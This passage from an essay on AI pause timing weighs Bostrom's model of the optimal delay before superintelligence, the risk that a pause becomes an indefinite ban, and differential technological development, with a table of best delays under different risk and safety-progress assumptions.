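Much of this result depends on two assumptions. The first is the large gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 33 percent, and the best delay would be about 11 years. The second is a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year (one divided by 40). In a world of roughly eight billion people, that would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times Bostrom's own figure. If the death rate instead starts at its real level, the formula gives a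 best delay of about 11 years even with the 1,400-year lifespan, or somewhat less because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

Bostrom also finds that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them. But if life after the transition would also be much better, their impatience can be a reason to go sooner. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and accounting for that caution lengthens the optimal delay. The old and the sick have the most to gain from speed. A medical breakthrough that slowed aging without superintelligence could make a much longer wait worthwhile, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely that is.

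The largest omission in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* is future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Bostrom himself argued in a 2003 paper that if they count, even a very long delay can be worth a small reduction in extinction risk. In a LessWrong discussion of the newer paper, he appears to have written that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* therefore shows that delay has a real downside and that a person could rationally accept a high risk for a chance at a much longer life, but it does not show that humanity as a whole should accept that risk.

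### A brake that sticks

A pause could also last much longer than intended. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, sees a considerable chance that a pause would become an indefinite ban, as the bans on human cloning have. Bostrom suggests that officials might decide each year that next year would be a better time to launch, like a swimmer who keeps putting off a plunge into cold water. If those in charge were always fairly young and healthy, they would have little personal reason to hurry. A worldwide enforcement system would add to the danger, because no country would be free to continue and the system itself could become oppressive.

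Supporters of a pause can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on an expiry date or on tests that would end the pause. Several readers of Grace's post asked for such conditions. Bostrom warns that sensible criteria would be hard to specify precisely, and a fixed date could arrive before the research is finished.

A ban is probably more likely to fail early than to last too long, because even a small yearly chance of collapse adds up over a century and competition would give each country a reason to leave. The danger of a ban lasting too long is greatest if a single government or international body controls all the advanced chips.

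### Slowing some technologies and speeding others

Much of the dispute assumes a single speed for all technology. Bostrom's alternative, which Aschenbrenner traces to a 2002 paper, is differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, because the risk depends on which arrives first. Aschenbrenner's original model expresses the idea in a formula:

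yearly risk = constant × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is the total output of ordinary goods, H is the total output of safety, and the exponents measure how strongly each affects the risk. If both exponents are 1, doubling everything leaves the risk unchanged, while doubling safety alone halves it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people design germs may do more good than changing the speed of all technology. In their example of the opposite mistake, protective tools improve on a fixed schedule and only the dangerous technology speeds up. The total future risk can then change from finite to infinite, in which case the chance of long-term survival falls to zero.

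In the timing model, better safety research raises r. If preparation removed about 20 percent of the danger each year instead of 10, the best delay in the safer world would fall from 23 years to 15, and the chance of survival would rise from 93.6 to 96 percent. Protection against pandemics and nuclear war would lower m, making a long wait less dangerous. People who want to slow AI and people who want to speed it up can therefore support much of the same work.

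The two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also more useful, which brings in money to build the next one. Kurzweil's point that technologies depend on one another also applies here. Differential development works best for research with few other uses, such as detecting new diseases early or testing AI systems for deception.

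### The quantities in dispute

The two sides differ most about how dangerous the transition would be today and how quickly preparation would make it safer. The table shows the best delay for several combinations of these two estimates, assuming that other dangers are 0.2 percent a year and that there is no rival.

| Chance of disaster today | Danger shrinks about 1% a year | About 10% a year | About 40% a year |
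|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 9 years | 5 years |
| 20% | 18 years | 23 years | 8 years |
| 95% | 174 years | 39 years | 11 years |

Delays are short on the right because the work is finished quickly. In the top left corner, waiting achieves too little to justify the other risks. Yudkowsky and Soares are near the bottom left because they think the danger is extreme and current methods are far from adequate.

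People still disagree about the yearly risk from everything else, the chance that a careless rival finishes first, how much more careless that rival would be, and whether to count only people alive today. Nobody has measured any of these well. Researchers could learn most about the rate of safety progress, by checking whether methods that work on one generation of AI still work on the next.

The best delay is under 40 years in eight of the table's nine combinations and more than a century in the other. A slowdown chosen purely for safety would therefore usually postpone a singularity without ruling it out before 2126.
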